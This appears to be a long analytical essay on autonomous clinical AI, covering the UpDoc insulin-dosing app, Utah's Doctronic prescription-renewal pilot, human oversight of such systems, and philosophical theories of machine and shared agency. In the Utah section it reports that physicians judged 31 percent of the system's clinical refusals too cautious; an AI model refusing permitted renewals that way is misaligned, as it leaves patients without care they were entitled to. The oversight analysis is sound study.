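The app UpDoc acts more often, and its actions are harder to undo. FDA's device database lists it as a drug-dose calculator cleared on December 23, 2025. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose, the glucose targets and the response to high or low readings. The patient, an adult with type 2 diabetes, reports her readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells her how much insulin to take.

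Suppose the clinician's plan starts at 10 units a day. The app adds 2 units if the average of three morning readings is above 130, subtracts 4 if any reading is below 70, and never goes above 40 units. A patient who keeps averaging 170 would move to 12 units, then 14, and could reach the maximum after 15 increases without anyone at the clinic approving any of them.

*The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that UpDoc's language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The same readings under the same plan therefore always give the same dose.

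FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to an older insulin system. The company supplied software tests and studies of whether people could use the app safely, but FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". DHInsights cites a 2023 trial in JAMA Network Open that found faster dosing, better adherence and better blood sugar control with the technology. That trial had only 32 patients and lasted eight weeks. Patients with the voice assistant reached their best dose after a median of 15 days, while most of the others had not reached theirs by the end. The trial took place before the founders set up UpDoc, so it tested a forerunner of the product FDA cleared.

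### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot has attracted the most attention, although its system has not yet acted alone. Doctronic, an AI company, runs a chatbot that handles prescription renewal requests. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company. The agreement runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. The service started in January 2026.

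The chatbot asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the patient to a physician. It is not allowed to start or change a treatment or renew controlled substances. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 permitted drugs, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression.

Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases for the prescription renewal pilot. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, clinicians review prescriptions soon after the system issues them, and in the third they check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check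 only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, much less than the state's wording suggests. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The published results therefore describe a system that advises physicians and cannot show what happens when it issues renewals without prior approval.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of all recommended renewals. For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals, about 65 that the first physician questioned and about 22 that neither approved.

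The 97 percent figure is generous, because a renewal counts as appropriate if either physician approves it. Adding a third reviewer could raise the figure without making the system safer. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample, and the state has since started an independent review. When the system declined to renew for clinical reasons, physicians considered 31 percent of those decisions too cautious.

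The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gave an update after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements with its physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found ways people might deliberately misuse the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

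In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason was fair for phase one, but it won't apply once physicians stop reviewing every renewal. The two sides have since formed a joint working group. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

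### What the clinician has to know

A doctor using advisory software decides whether this patient should take 14 units tonight, but with UpDoc she has to decide in advance which doses would be acceptable over the coming weeks, without knowing what the circumstances will be. A high maximum dose could let the app make a serious mistake, while a low one sends more patients back to her.

Checking afterwards has different limits. If Utah's system issued all 720 renewals and physicians reviewed a random tenth, the reviewers would expect to see only about 2 of the 22 renewals that neither physician approved. A sample like this helps the state estimate how often the system is wrong, but it does little for the other 20 patients. Later review also works better for some treatments than others. A pharmacist can often cancel a doubtful renewal the next day, but nobody can remove insulin that a patient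 received the night before.

Airline pilots had similar trouble supervising automation long before doctors did. In 1989, the researcher Earl Wiener reported that pilots often asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. A clinician supervising an automated system needs similar information.

| What she needs to know | Insulin app | Prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|
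| Current state | The dose and targets in use, and when the last reading arrived | Which drugs the system may renew and what it knows about the patient |
| What it has done | Each dose change and the readings behind it | Each renewal and the patient's answers |
| What it will do next | The dose it will give if tomorrow's reading is high | Whether it will renew again before the patient sees a doctor |
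| When it hands over | Which readings or symptoms stop the advice, and who then hears about it | Which answers send the patient to a physician, and how soon one responds |

The first row can change without the doctor doing anything. The FDA approved in advance a plan that lets UpDoc's makers change the default glucose target, the number of readings in an average, the highest dose a clinician can set and the definition of some symptoms. The company must test the changes and tell users about them, but a busy doctor may miss the notice and keep supervising UpDoc as if it hadn't changed.

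Handovers are risky because a patient who sends no alarming readings may be doing well or may have stopped measuring. If the clinic hears only about high and low readings, it can't tell which.

In Utah, the patient's regular doctor may learn of a renewal only if the patient mentions it, because the agreement exempts Doctronic's technology from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The system may also lack information about the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

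### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of control in 2018 that does not require a person to approve each action. They wrote it mainly for autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. A system is under "meaningful human control" if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** its behavior responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
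- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for it.

UpDoc responds to the reasons the clinician has built into the plan, so it meets the tracking condition for those reasons. Suppose a 78-year-old patient lives with her husband, who would notice if her blood sugar fell dangerously low at night, so her doctor chooses a fairly strict target. When her readings rise, UpDoc raises the dose, as the doctor intended.

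Then the husband dies. Low glucose at night is now much more dangerous, and the doctor would want a more relaxed target. But the readings look the same, so the app keeps aiming for the old target. It still follows the doctor's instructions but no longer responds to her reasons for them. The clinic could reduce this problem by having someone ask every few months whether anything has changed at home. The app could ask too, as long as the answer reaches someone who can change the target.

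The tracing condition is easier to meet with a fixed dosing rule than with an opaque network. A doctor meets it if she chose the target and the maximum dose and can work out what the app will do with a given reading. She probably doesn't meet it if she accepted the default settings for 300 patients without reading them, although her name is on every plan. The same applies if she leaves and a colleague inherits the patients.

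The condition is weaker than it sounds because someone far from the patient, such as an engineer at the company, could satisfy it by understanding the system. That would be little help to a nurse with a question during a night shift. Utah's agreement also protects Doctronic's clinicians from certain licensing penalties when they serve only as the named prescriber and have no contact with the patient. The clinician named on a prescription may not have understood how the system decided to renew it.

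On the other hand, approving every action doesn't guarantee control, as the example of the insurer's physician with one minute per file showed.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) set stricter terms, including that clinical judgment come first and that nobody force automation on clinicians. Taken literally, the first requirement would rule out the eye screening, where no clinician judges the photograph. Yet they also say it would be a failure of professional responsibility to refuse, without justification, a tool that demonstrably reduces errors. One way to reconcile these positions is for clinicians to judge which tool to use and for which patients, and let the tool read the photograph.

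### What health professionals expect

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about "agentic" AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps of work by themselves (*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, 2026). Most of the 25 described what they expected, since few such systems are in use. They had volunteered, and the interviewer explained agentic AI to them first.

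Participants in a study by Mache and colleagues were fairly comfortable with letting software schedule appointments, write documentation and coordinate referrals, but worried more about clinical tasks that involve risk or judgment. They hoped the software would save them time but doubted they would keep all the time they saved. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," said one nurse, who expected to spend her time watching the system instead. Mache and colleagues call this "second-order workload".

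Whether automating a task saves time depends on how long the result takes to check. If a referral takes a nurse six minutes and checking the software's version takes two, she saves four minutes. But if one referral in five takes another eight minutes to fix, the average saving falls to 2.4 minutes, and she has to stay alert for the whole list. One nurse worried that she would never feel finished, because the system would keep running after her shift.

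Physicians and nurses expected to remain responsible for what the system did. One nurse said that a patient harmed by the AI would come to the staff, who would have to deal with it even though they hadn't made the decision.

### Might medicine's morals change too?

*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) examines whether medical AI might change ethical standards themselves. Most ethical debate about medical AI is about whether a system might break existing standards, for example by harming patients or exposing their data. Mechanical ventilators had a similar effect on standards when they changed how people understood death. Ranisch and Salloch use a classification by John Danaher and Henrik Sætra to look for such changes in how people make decisions, relate to each other and perceive moral situations.

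New options can create new duties. If a network of AI agents became clearly better at diagnosis, a doctor who didn't use it might seem negligent. Patients might have to give up some privacy to benefit from it. Doctors might supervise software much as they now supervise junior colleagues.

The relationship between patient and doctor could change because both would deal with several agents, some perhaps run by an insurer. Patients might expect the doctor to explain and vouch for all of these agents. Patients might also come to expect a chatbot's patience and confident tone from doctors, which would pressure doctors to sound more certain than they are.

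The argument about perception is that a task can look trivial once a machine does it. In a possible example from Utah, Doctronic's proposal describes prescription renewals as "repetitive administrative tasks", while the medical board worried about side effects and interactions. A doctor can also use a renewal to ask whether the patient still needs the drug. If everyone comes to see renewals as paperwork, fewer people may ask, even though no rule has changed.

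Ranisch and Salloch don't assume that such changes are bad. If the doctor-patient relationship matters partly because it helps people get well, some of its customs could reasonably give way to something that works better. But they want designs that hospitals can reverse. Their paper is a preprint that they describe as informed speculation, and it doesn't measure how far any of these changes has gone. A hospital could look for early signs, for instance by asking patients each year whom they expect to explain a decision.

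### The case for letting it act

The strongest evidence for autonomy concerns access to care. In a 2024 trial in Nature Communications, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered young people with diabetes either an autonomous eye examination at their clinic or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had been examined, compared with 22 percent of the second. A slightly less accurate test can find more disease if many more patients take it. For example, if 200 of 1,000 patients have retinopathy, a specialist who misses no cases but sees only 22 percent of the patients would find about 44 cases, while software with 87 percent sensitivity, used on everyone, would find about 174.

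Doctronic makes a similar argument about renewals. All but five of Utah's counties have areas with too few primary care doctors, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may suffer more from a delay than from a renewal without a conversation. The company also says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a careful chatbot may ask more questions than the patient's doctor would have. But nobody has yet shown that patients in the pilot take their medicines more reliably.

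In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta favors giving AI limited autonomy within boundaries that clinicians set. He also warns against AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. Even when such care is better than none, it can become an excuse for not offering poor patients anything better.

Autonomous systems can also act faster and more consistently than a clinic. UpDoc can adjust a dose between appointments, and it enforces the maximum dose, which a clinician might forget at the end of a long shift. But the same consistency means that a faulty rule can affect every patient on the system in the same week, whereas one doctor's misunderstanding affects only her own patients.

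Supporters can also point out that routine approval may protect patients less than it appears to. If those 22 renewals in 720 really were mistakes, a physician who approved the whole list without reading it would still be right 97 percent of the time. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that clinicians wrongly accept an AI's confirmation of their own mistaken view in 5 to 30 percent of decisions. An approval step that catches few errors still delays every patient. This is a good argument against careless approval, but a hospital could improve the review instead of abolishing it.

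### The case against

Rare errors are hard to detect before a system begins acting without physician review. In Utah, physicians were to review the output for the first 250 patients. If the system made a dangerous mistake in one patient in 1,000, they would have a 78 percent chance of seeing no such mistakes in that group. Among 100,000 patients, the same system would endanger about 100. A perfect record in 250 patients is statistically compatible with a dangerous error rate as high as about 1.2 percent.

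The system can reduce this risk by handing over unusual cases, but only if it can identify them. Handing over too many defeats the purpose of letting the system act on its own. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many refusals too cautious. That would help patients who were refused for no good reason, but it could also approve some renewals that the system was right to refuse. The company will need to report how often each happens.

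Errors can also compound when a system takes several steps. Ranisch and Salloch write that the weakest step limits the reliability of such a chain, but the chain may be considerably less reliable than that step. If five steps are each right 98 percent of the time, with independent errors that no later step corrects, the whole chain is right only about 90 percent of the time.

UpDoc's fixed algorithm does not remove this problem, because it relies on the readings it receives. If the language model repeatedly records a spoken "115" as "150" and nobody notices, the algorithm will correctly calculate an increase that the patient doesn't need. A glucose meter that sends its readings directly avoids this particular mistake.

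People are also poor at watching for rare events. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, observers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. A clinician supervising a reliable system has a similar job, and one of the German nurses feared that people would "stop questioning the system because it usually works". Clinicians could therefore be less attentive when a more reliable system fails.

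Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners notice. While physicians still review every renewal, Utah could similarly add invented requests that have a clear reason to be refused. If the physicians catch nearly all of them, their 91 percent agreement is reassuring. If they approve most of them, the first phase has not tested the system's safety very well, and the state should learn that before the second phase begins.

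## Is the machine an agent, and what must an account of shared agency explain?

Software companies now call many of their products "agents", including some that only answer questions. AI researchers often use the word without implying that a system has experiences or can bear moral responsibility. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, describes a tension between this usage and that of philosophers. If decision-support software is an agent, it may be the clinician's partner in a decision, though possibly a poor one, whereas if it is a tool, she can share the decision only with other people.

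One fictional case, based on how Penda's AI Consult works, is enough to compare the theories. A mother brings her three-year-old, who has a cough and a runny nose, to a clinic like Penda's. The clinical officer hears a clear chest, records a viral cold and adds amoxicillin, an antibiotic, partly because the mother has asked for one. When the officer leaves the medicines field, a red pop-up appears with a message that her notes contain no sign of a bacterial infection and a suggestion to remove the antibiotic. The officer deletes the amoxicillin and tells the mother how to treat the cough at home.

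### Does the software act?

The standard view of agency in philosophy is demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and acting always involves doing something intentionally, usually for a reason. In Donald Davidson's early version, a reason combines something the agent wants with a belief about how to get it. The clinical officer wants to spare the child a useless drug and believes that amoxicillin does nothing for a cold, so she deletes the amoxicillin. Disappointing the mother is also something she does, even though she doesn't intend it, because she does it by intentionally deleting the drug.

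The pop-up changed the prescription too, but on this view the software acted only if it wanted something and had beliefs about how to get it. Many philosophers would deny that software has wants or beliefs. If they are right, it is an instrument. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI lacks genuine agency, partly because it operates within objectives that people programmed. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes reserving the word "agent" for entities that things can be "up to". It wasn't up to AI Consult whether to comment on the amoxicillin, since the record system sends it the notes whenever the clinical officer finishes a field. She doesn't have much freedom either, with a guideline to follow and a full waiting room,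 but she can ask whether the guideline fits this child and refuse to apply it.

Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Daniel Dennett thought it appropriate to attribute them to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behavior. A clinical officer might predict the alerts by supposing that the software "wants" complete notes, and on Dennett's view that attribution could be appropriate. Most defenders of the standard theory instead require the right kind of internal states, which nobody can identify from an alert alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can also treat the standard theory as an account of one central kind of agency and accept that there are simpler kinds.

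In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define agency without requiring mental states. Their criteria are whether a system responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy) and can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

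To the clinical officer using it, AI Consult is interactive, because the color changes after she finishes a field, but not autonomous, because nothing happens until then. A nurse across the room who sees only the color might think it turned red by itself. The model isn't adaptable during the visit, because it doesn't change its rules. But Penda's staff revised its instructions over the months of their study, and a clinical officer who didn't know this might think the software had learned.

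Awkwardly, this means a hospital could apparently turn a tool into an agent by hiding how it works. Floridi and Sanders could reply that some levels of abstraction suit a purpose better than others. To find out who should correct a bad alert, one would take the view of the people who write the instructions, who see the alert following rules that people set. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how human moral agents differ from computers. It also discusses whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. That question doesn't yet arise for AI Consult, because people rewrite it.

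Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility. They call an agent morally good if all its actions stay within a set threshold and evil if any action crosses it. If decision-support software counted as an agent and recommended a dangerous dose, it would be evil in this technical sense, although nobody would have to blame it. A hospital could then withdraw the software without asking what it meant to do. But hospitals already withdraw faulty infusion pumps without calling them agents or evil, so it isn't obvious what those terms add.

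### Agency by degrees

Others no longer look for a yes-or-no answer. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) suggests thinking of agency in terms of several dimensions, each more or less developed, instead of seeking one correct definition. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes five such dimensions, which together give a system's "agency profile". Ranisch and Salloch use his account to discuss medical AI.

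Dung thinks a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent. A system is minimally goal-directed if it helps to think of it as seeking or maintaining certain states. Bacteria qualify because they avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it has no state that it keeps returning to. Dung allows that a large language model has the goal of predicting text accurately, so AI Consult is probably only just minimally goal-directed.

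Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone's deliberate intervention. Dung says ChatGPT lacks it because it waits for a prompt. AI Consult is a borderline case because the clinical officer doesn't prompt it but triggers it as a side effect of moving to the next field.

Planning means making decisions that build on one another over time. It requires having learned that an action can be worth taking for what it makes possible later. AI Consult comments on each set of notes as it arrives and pursues no plan for the child. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a related measure, goal complexity, which depends on how many steps a goal takes, how many aims compete and what constraints apply. Its values range from low for switching off a light to high for finding a life partner. Checking one prescription against a guideline is nearly as simple as switching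 off a light, while persuading a worried mother to go home without antibiotics is much harder.

Dung proposes that a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and so endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could qualify in some other way, and he doesn't require consciousness. A reason displayed in a pop-up is weak evidence that a system has beliefs or can reflect in this way, since a language model's explanation may not match what produced its output.

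Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without somebody else's help. Dung says that a machine lacks even minimal efficacy if it only presents information for a person to act on. If it acts while a person supervises, its efficacy is low. The red alert therefore scores zero, or slightly above zero if one counts its blocking the next screen until the clinician acknowledges it. If Penda allowed the same software to delete antibiotics itself, the software's efficacy would rise even with the same model.

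| Condition | Does AI Consult meet it? |
|---|---|
| Standard view: acts for its own reasons | No, on most versions |
| Floridi and Sanders: interactivity | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders: autonomy | Not from the clinical officer's chair |
| Floridi and Sanders: adaptability | Only if Penda's revisions count |
| Dung: goal-directedness | Barely |
| Dung: autonomy | Borderline |
| Dung: efficacy | No, or almost none |
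| Dung: planning | Very little at most |
| Dung: intentionality | Nothing in its behavior shows it |

Efficacy is the dimension that fits clinical decisions worst, because it leaves out influence. An alert that every clinician obeys scores the same as one that every clinician ignores. Dung accepts a similar result for people, saying that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, lacks efficacy. If she were a physician who spelled out a prescription by blinking, and the ward carried it out at once, she would have guided the treatment, but her efficacy would still be zero. On a strict reading, the insulin app UpDoc would also score zero, even if the patient always took exactly the dose on the screen, because she gives herself the injection.

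### Do the clinician and the software act together?

The software might take part in shared agency even if it is not much of an agent on its own. Philosophers have detailed accounts of what it takes for people to act together, and the best known is Michael Bratman's. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) builds his account from the ordinary plans of individuals. His example is two people who travel to Boston together.

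Each person intends that they both make the trip. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out taking the other by force. They intend their detailed plans to fit together, and they respond to each other along the way. Each keeps the intention, other things being equal, only as long as the other does. All of this is largely out in the open, so each can know it about the other.

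In the clinic, two pairs might meet these conditions: the clinical officer and the software, or the clinical officer and the mother.

| Bratman's condition | Clinical officer and software | Clinical officer and mother |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they treat the child together | Only she can intend it | Yes |
| Each intends this to work through the other's intention | No | Yes, if neither tricks or bullies the other |
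| Each intends their plans to fit and responds to the other | She may, but the software only reacts to her notes | Yes, if they talk about the antibiotic |
| Each intention depends on the other's | No, the alerts continue whatever she intends | Yes, since neither can treat the child alone |
| Both can know how things stand | She can, in part | Yes, if she mentions the alert |

The software comes closest to meeting the condition about plans. It responds to the clinical officer's notes, she responds to its alert, and the color turns green. But Bratman's condition, which *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* quotes, requires this responsiveness to track "the end intended by each", and AI Consult tracks only the text. If the clinical officer left the amoxicillin in place and typed that she had heard crackles in the chest, the alert might also disappear, and the child would be no better off.

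Bratman also expects partners to help each other. If his fellow traveler can't manage the luggage, he has a reason to carry some of it. When AI Consult flagged injections for a vomiting patient, it gave the clinician no such help. A colleague who shared her aim would have seen the difficulty and suggested another way to give the drug.

A clinician and software can interact smoothly without sharing an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, Bratman's account of shared intention requires people to intend that their plans fit together, but the plans don't have to fit in fact. Two travelers can share an intention and still book different flights by mistake. Conversely, people on a crowded sidewalk adjust to each other without walking together, an example Bratman takes from Margaret Gilbert. A clinical officer who has learned to write notes that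 don't set off alerts may be adjusting to the software in much the same way.

Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient, and he allows that other mechanisms might also produce shared agency. Because the software doesn't meet his conditions, his theory gives no reason to say that she and the software are acting together, but it doesn't rule that out. He has also limited his claims to small groups without unequal authority. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008) includes two people singing a duet but excludes an orchestra with a conductor. A clinic where the employer ranks its staff by unresolved alerts is somewhat like the orchestra, because the employer has authority over the staff.

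The theory is more useful for the clinical officer and the mother. They can act together even if their reasons differ, as long as their intentions fit together. Suppose they have agreed on amoxicillin, and the clinical officer then deletes it without telling the mother. She leaves with a plan that she didn't make. The software has disrupted a shared decision that it was not a party to.

### Who owes what to whom?

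Gilbert thinks that the kind of intentions Bratman describes aren't enough for shared intention. *Shared intention and personal intentions* explains shared intention as a joint commitment, which people make together and none of them can cancel alone. Her obligation criterion requires an account to show that the parties owe it to each other to do their part. She also defends a disjunction criterion, by which people can share an intention that none of them personally has. For example, two hikers who have agreed to climb a hill may both secretly give up halfway, but in Gilbert's view they still share the intention until they call off the climb together.

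Under the disjunction criterion, the machine's lack of personal intentions would no longer rule it out, but it would still have to enter into the commitment, which it can't do. If AI Consult fails to show an alert, the clinical officer can report a fault, but she can't reproach the software for letting her down. Nor does the software have a complaint against her if she ignores it.

Bratman denies that acting together always creates obligations. In his example, the members of a string quartet have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing, yet they can still play beautifully together. His dispute with Gilbert matters less in a clinic than it seems to, because the clinical officer owes the child good care whether or not she has made a joint commitment with anyone. But Gilbert's theory does explain why it can be wrong to change an agreed plan without telling the mother,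 even if the new plan is better.

### The clinic as the other agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organization can itself be an agent. To be one, it needs something like beliefs and aims and the ability to act on them. Its judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose three physicians must decide whether to give a child an antibiotic, and their rule is to give it if the infection is probably bacterial and she isn't allergic. One physician thinks both conditions hold. Another thinks the infection is bacterial but suspects an allergy. The third sees no allergy but thinks the infection is viral. A majority accepts each condition, so the group will give the drug if it votes on the conditions and applies the rule, even though two of the three physicians would withhold it.

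Penda is plausibly a group agent, since it has aims, collects information about its visits, and changed what it did when clinicians left too many alerts unresolved. If it is one, the red alert is one of the ways Penda checks its staff's prescriptions. The clinical officer then shares her decision more with her employer than with a chatbot, because the chatbot delivers her employer's instructions. This account fits the ranking of clinicians better than any theory that covers only her and the screen. It fits less well in one respect, since OpenAI trained the model and Penda can't control everything that affects the model's answers.

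She and the software don't make up a group agent by themselves, at least not in this visit, because as a pair they have no aims or judgments that last from one patient to the next.

Writing in 2018 about self-driving cars and military robots, Sven Nyholm proposed that some machines have a limited kind of agency under human supervision. On his account, such a machine can pursue a goal in a narrow field, follow rules and defer to a person who can stop it, but it cannot answer criticism as a responsible person can. He sees the human as the senior partner, who sets the goal and carries most of the responsibility.

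This describes UpDoc fairly well but fits the red alert badly, because at Penda the software also supervises the clinical officer. She can leave an alert unresolved, but she can't rewrite the software's instructions or switch it off. The software checks everything she writes, and her employer counts the results. If anyone supervises the software, it is the staff who maintain it, and they are not present when she sees the child.

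### Leaving out the second agent

An account can also describe how the decision came about without looking for a second agent. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins did this for navigation on a US Navy ship in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down and another drew lines on a chart. Nobody worked out the ship's position alone, and the instruments did part of the job. Hutchins called this distributed cognition.

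The prescription has a similar history. The mother described the cough, and the clinical officer listened to the chest and made notes. The model compared those notes with a guideline that Penda's staff had summarized for it. The designers of the record system had made red alerts block the next screen. This account needs no theory of machine intentions, and it helps Penda see where to intervene. If the alert appeared before the clinical officer talked to the mother about antibiotics, the officer might not have to take back a promise to prescribe them.

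The philosopher Brey (2014) likewise prefers to treat artifacts as "moral factors" in an arrangement of people and things, not as moral agents. The rule that a clinician must acknowledge a red alert is such a factor, because it makes some choices easier than others. Bankuoru Egala, Afful-Dadzie and Boateng (2026), in *Human–AI Co‑Agency in Clinical Decision-Making*, plan to study how clinicians and systems in Ghana delegate, share, override and reclaim authority in everyday work. They have no results yet, but the verbs are well chosen because they describe changes over time that a fixed label such as "tool" or "agent" would miss.

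The obvious objection is that a description of the process leaves out who decided. If the mother asks why her child got no antibiotic, "it emerged from the interaction of several components" does not answer her. Hutchins's ship still had an officer in charge. A defender can reply that the description can include who was allowed to sign. That is true, but it has to be added deliberately, because a diagram of information passing between boxes looks the same whether or not one of the boxes represents a person who can refuse.

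### Which theory meets the three requirements?

Braun and colleagues asked for an account that identifies all the agents involved, defines how the machine affects decisions and reconsiders how much people know about it. No single theory does all of this.

The standard view covers a wider range of agents than its reputation suggests. It excludes the software but includes everyone who acted intentionally, such as the person who wrote the instructions and the manager who introduced the ranking. List and Pettit also count the clinic itself as an agent. Bratman and Gilbert say the most about the clinical officer and the mother, and little about people who contributed months earlier.

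Dung's distinction between informing and acting is useful for understanding the machine's influence, but it doesn't separate a persuasive alert from a useless one, which a description of the process can do. Judging by the gap in unresolved red alerts between Penda's two groups, the tool and the coaching together probably changed how the visit ended in about 20 of every 100 visits, though nobody can say which ones.

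Most of these theories are least useful for understanding the users' knowledge. Bratman requires the participants to know about each other's intentions, but a clinician can know what everyone intends without knowing how often the software is wrong. An account of that knowledge has to come from medical ethics rather than theories of agency.

### What she needs in order to decide for herself

Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, ask when a physician who uses decision-support software is still making her own decision. They first ask why physicians should have autonomy at all. In their view, a patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason or none because it is her own life, but a physician has no such right to be arbitrary. Physicians have discretion because general rules can't cover every patient, and patients do better if someone can depart from the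 rules. They therefore accept that a physician's autonomy may shrink if something else serves patients better, but they think current systems are too limited to justify this.

To exercise this autonomy, she needs enough information about the software and its output, enough competence to use it, and the freedom to deviate from it when justified. With the red alert, she has each of these only in part.

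The clinical officer gets a color, a reason and a suggestion. She can compare the reason with her notes, which helps. Funer and Wiesing don't require her to understand how the model works, but they want somebody to have evaluated it reliably first and her to be able to judge whether its advice suits this patient. It would also help her to know how often red alerts about antibiotics are right at her clinic.

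According to a list that Funer and Wiesing cite, competence includes understanding what goes into the system, knowing which task it was built for, and being aware of how using it affects one's own skills. The clinician also has to explain the advice to the mother and fit it to what the mother wants. If she can't, Funer and Wiesing fear that the machine's recommendation will replace the patient's preferences. The red alert gives her a medical argument, but it doesn't help her with a parent who has walked two hours to the clinic and expects to leave with medicine.

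Freedom to deviate is the condition most in doubt. Nobody orders her to delete the amoxicillin, but Funer and Wiesing warn that recommendations can become "quasi-commands" if physicians fear the legal consequences of not following them. Financial incentives and lack of time can have a similar effect. Penda's ranking is another such pressure, even though Penda meant it as encouragement.

On their view, pressure isn't always wrong. Penda could justify a good deal of it if following the alerts made patients healthier than leaving the decision to clinicians, but its trial hasn't shown that. In the meantime, Penda could use pressure better, for example by asking clinicians to respond to every red alert, whether or not they agree with it.

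The main weakness of these conditions is the word "sufficient". Funer and Wiesing say that the necessary information varies with the consequences of the decision. That is right, but it leaves a clinic to set its own standard, which could be whatever its staff already know. Funer and Wiesing do name one design to avoid, in which the rules require a physician to review the output but the task exceeds what she can do. A likely example is a five-minute visit with six alerts.

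### Four meanings of "who guides"

People who ask who guides a clinical decision may want to know who caused the choice, who had authority over it, who had the reasons for it, or who answers for it. In the simplest case, an experienced doctor working alone, the answer to all four questions is the same. When a decision-support machine issues an alert, the answers can differ.

| Who … | If she listens to the chest again and agrees | If she deletes the drug to clear the alert |
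|---|---|---|
| causes the choice? | The alert and her second look | The alert and Penda's ranking |
| has authority over it? | The clinical officer | The clinical officer |
| has the reasons for it? | The clinical officer | Mainly the people who wrote the guideline |
| answers for it? | The clinical officer, and Penda for the alert | The clinical officer, and Penda for the alert and the ranking |

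The alert is a cause if the clinician would have left the amoxicillin in place without it. That can be true even if the software is a simple instrument, so there is no need to settle whether it is an agent. Whether the alert is a cause also depends on facts unrelated to the software. If the pharmacist would have refused the prescription, the child would have gone home without antibiotics regardless of the alert.

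Authority belongs to whoever is entitled to make the decision. The clinical officer can prescribe the drug or decline to. The mother can refuse a treatment but can't demand one. The software can interrupt but isn't entitled to decide. If Penda allowed it to delete antibiotic prescriptions by itself, it would be acting on a permission that Penda could withdraw.

It is harder to say who has the reasons for the choice. In the left-hand column, the clinical officer has found that the child's chest is clear and has a guideline that supports her, so she could defend the choice to a colleague. In the right-hand column, she has a reason to get rid of the alert but none that concerns the child. There is still a good medical reason for the choice, because researchers have found that antibiotics don't help against colds. But the people who know that reason have never met the child and can't tell whether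 the child is an exception.

Answering for a choice means having to explain it and, if it was wrong, put it right. The clinical officer can't pass this responsibility to the software. But if she acted under pressure from her employer, Penda, it would be unfair to leave all of it with her, and Penda has to explain the pressure.

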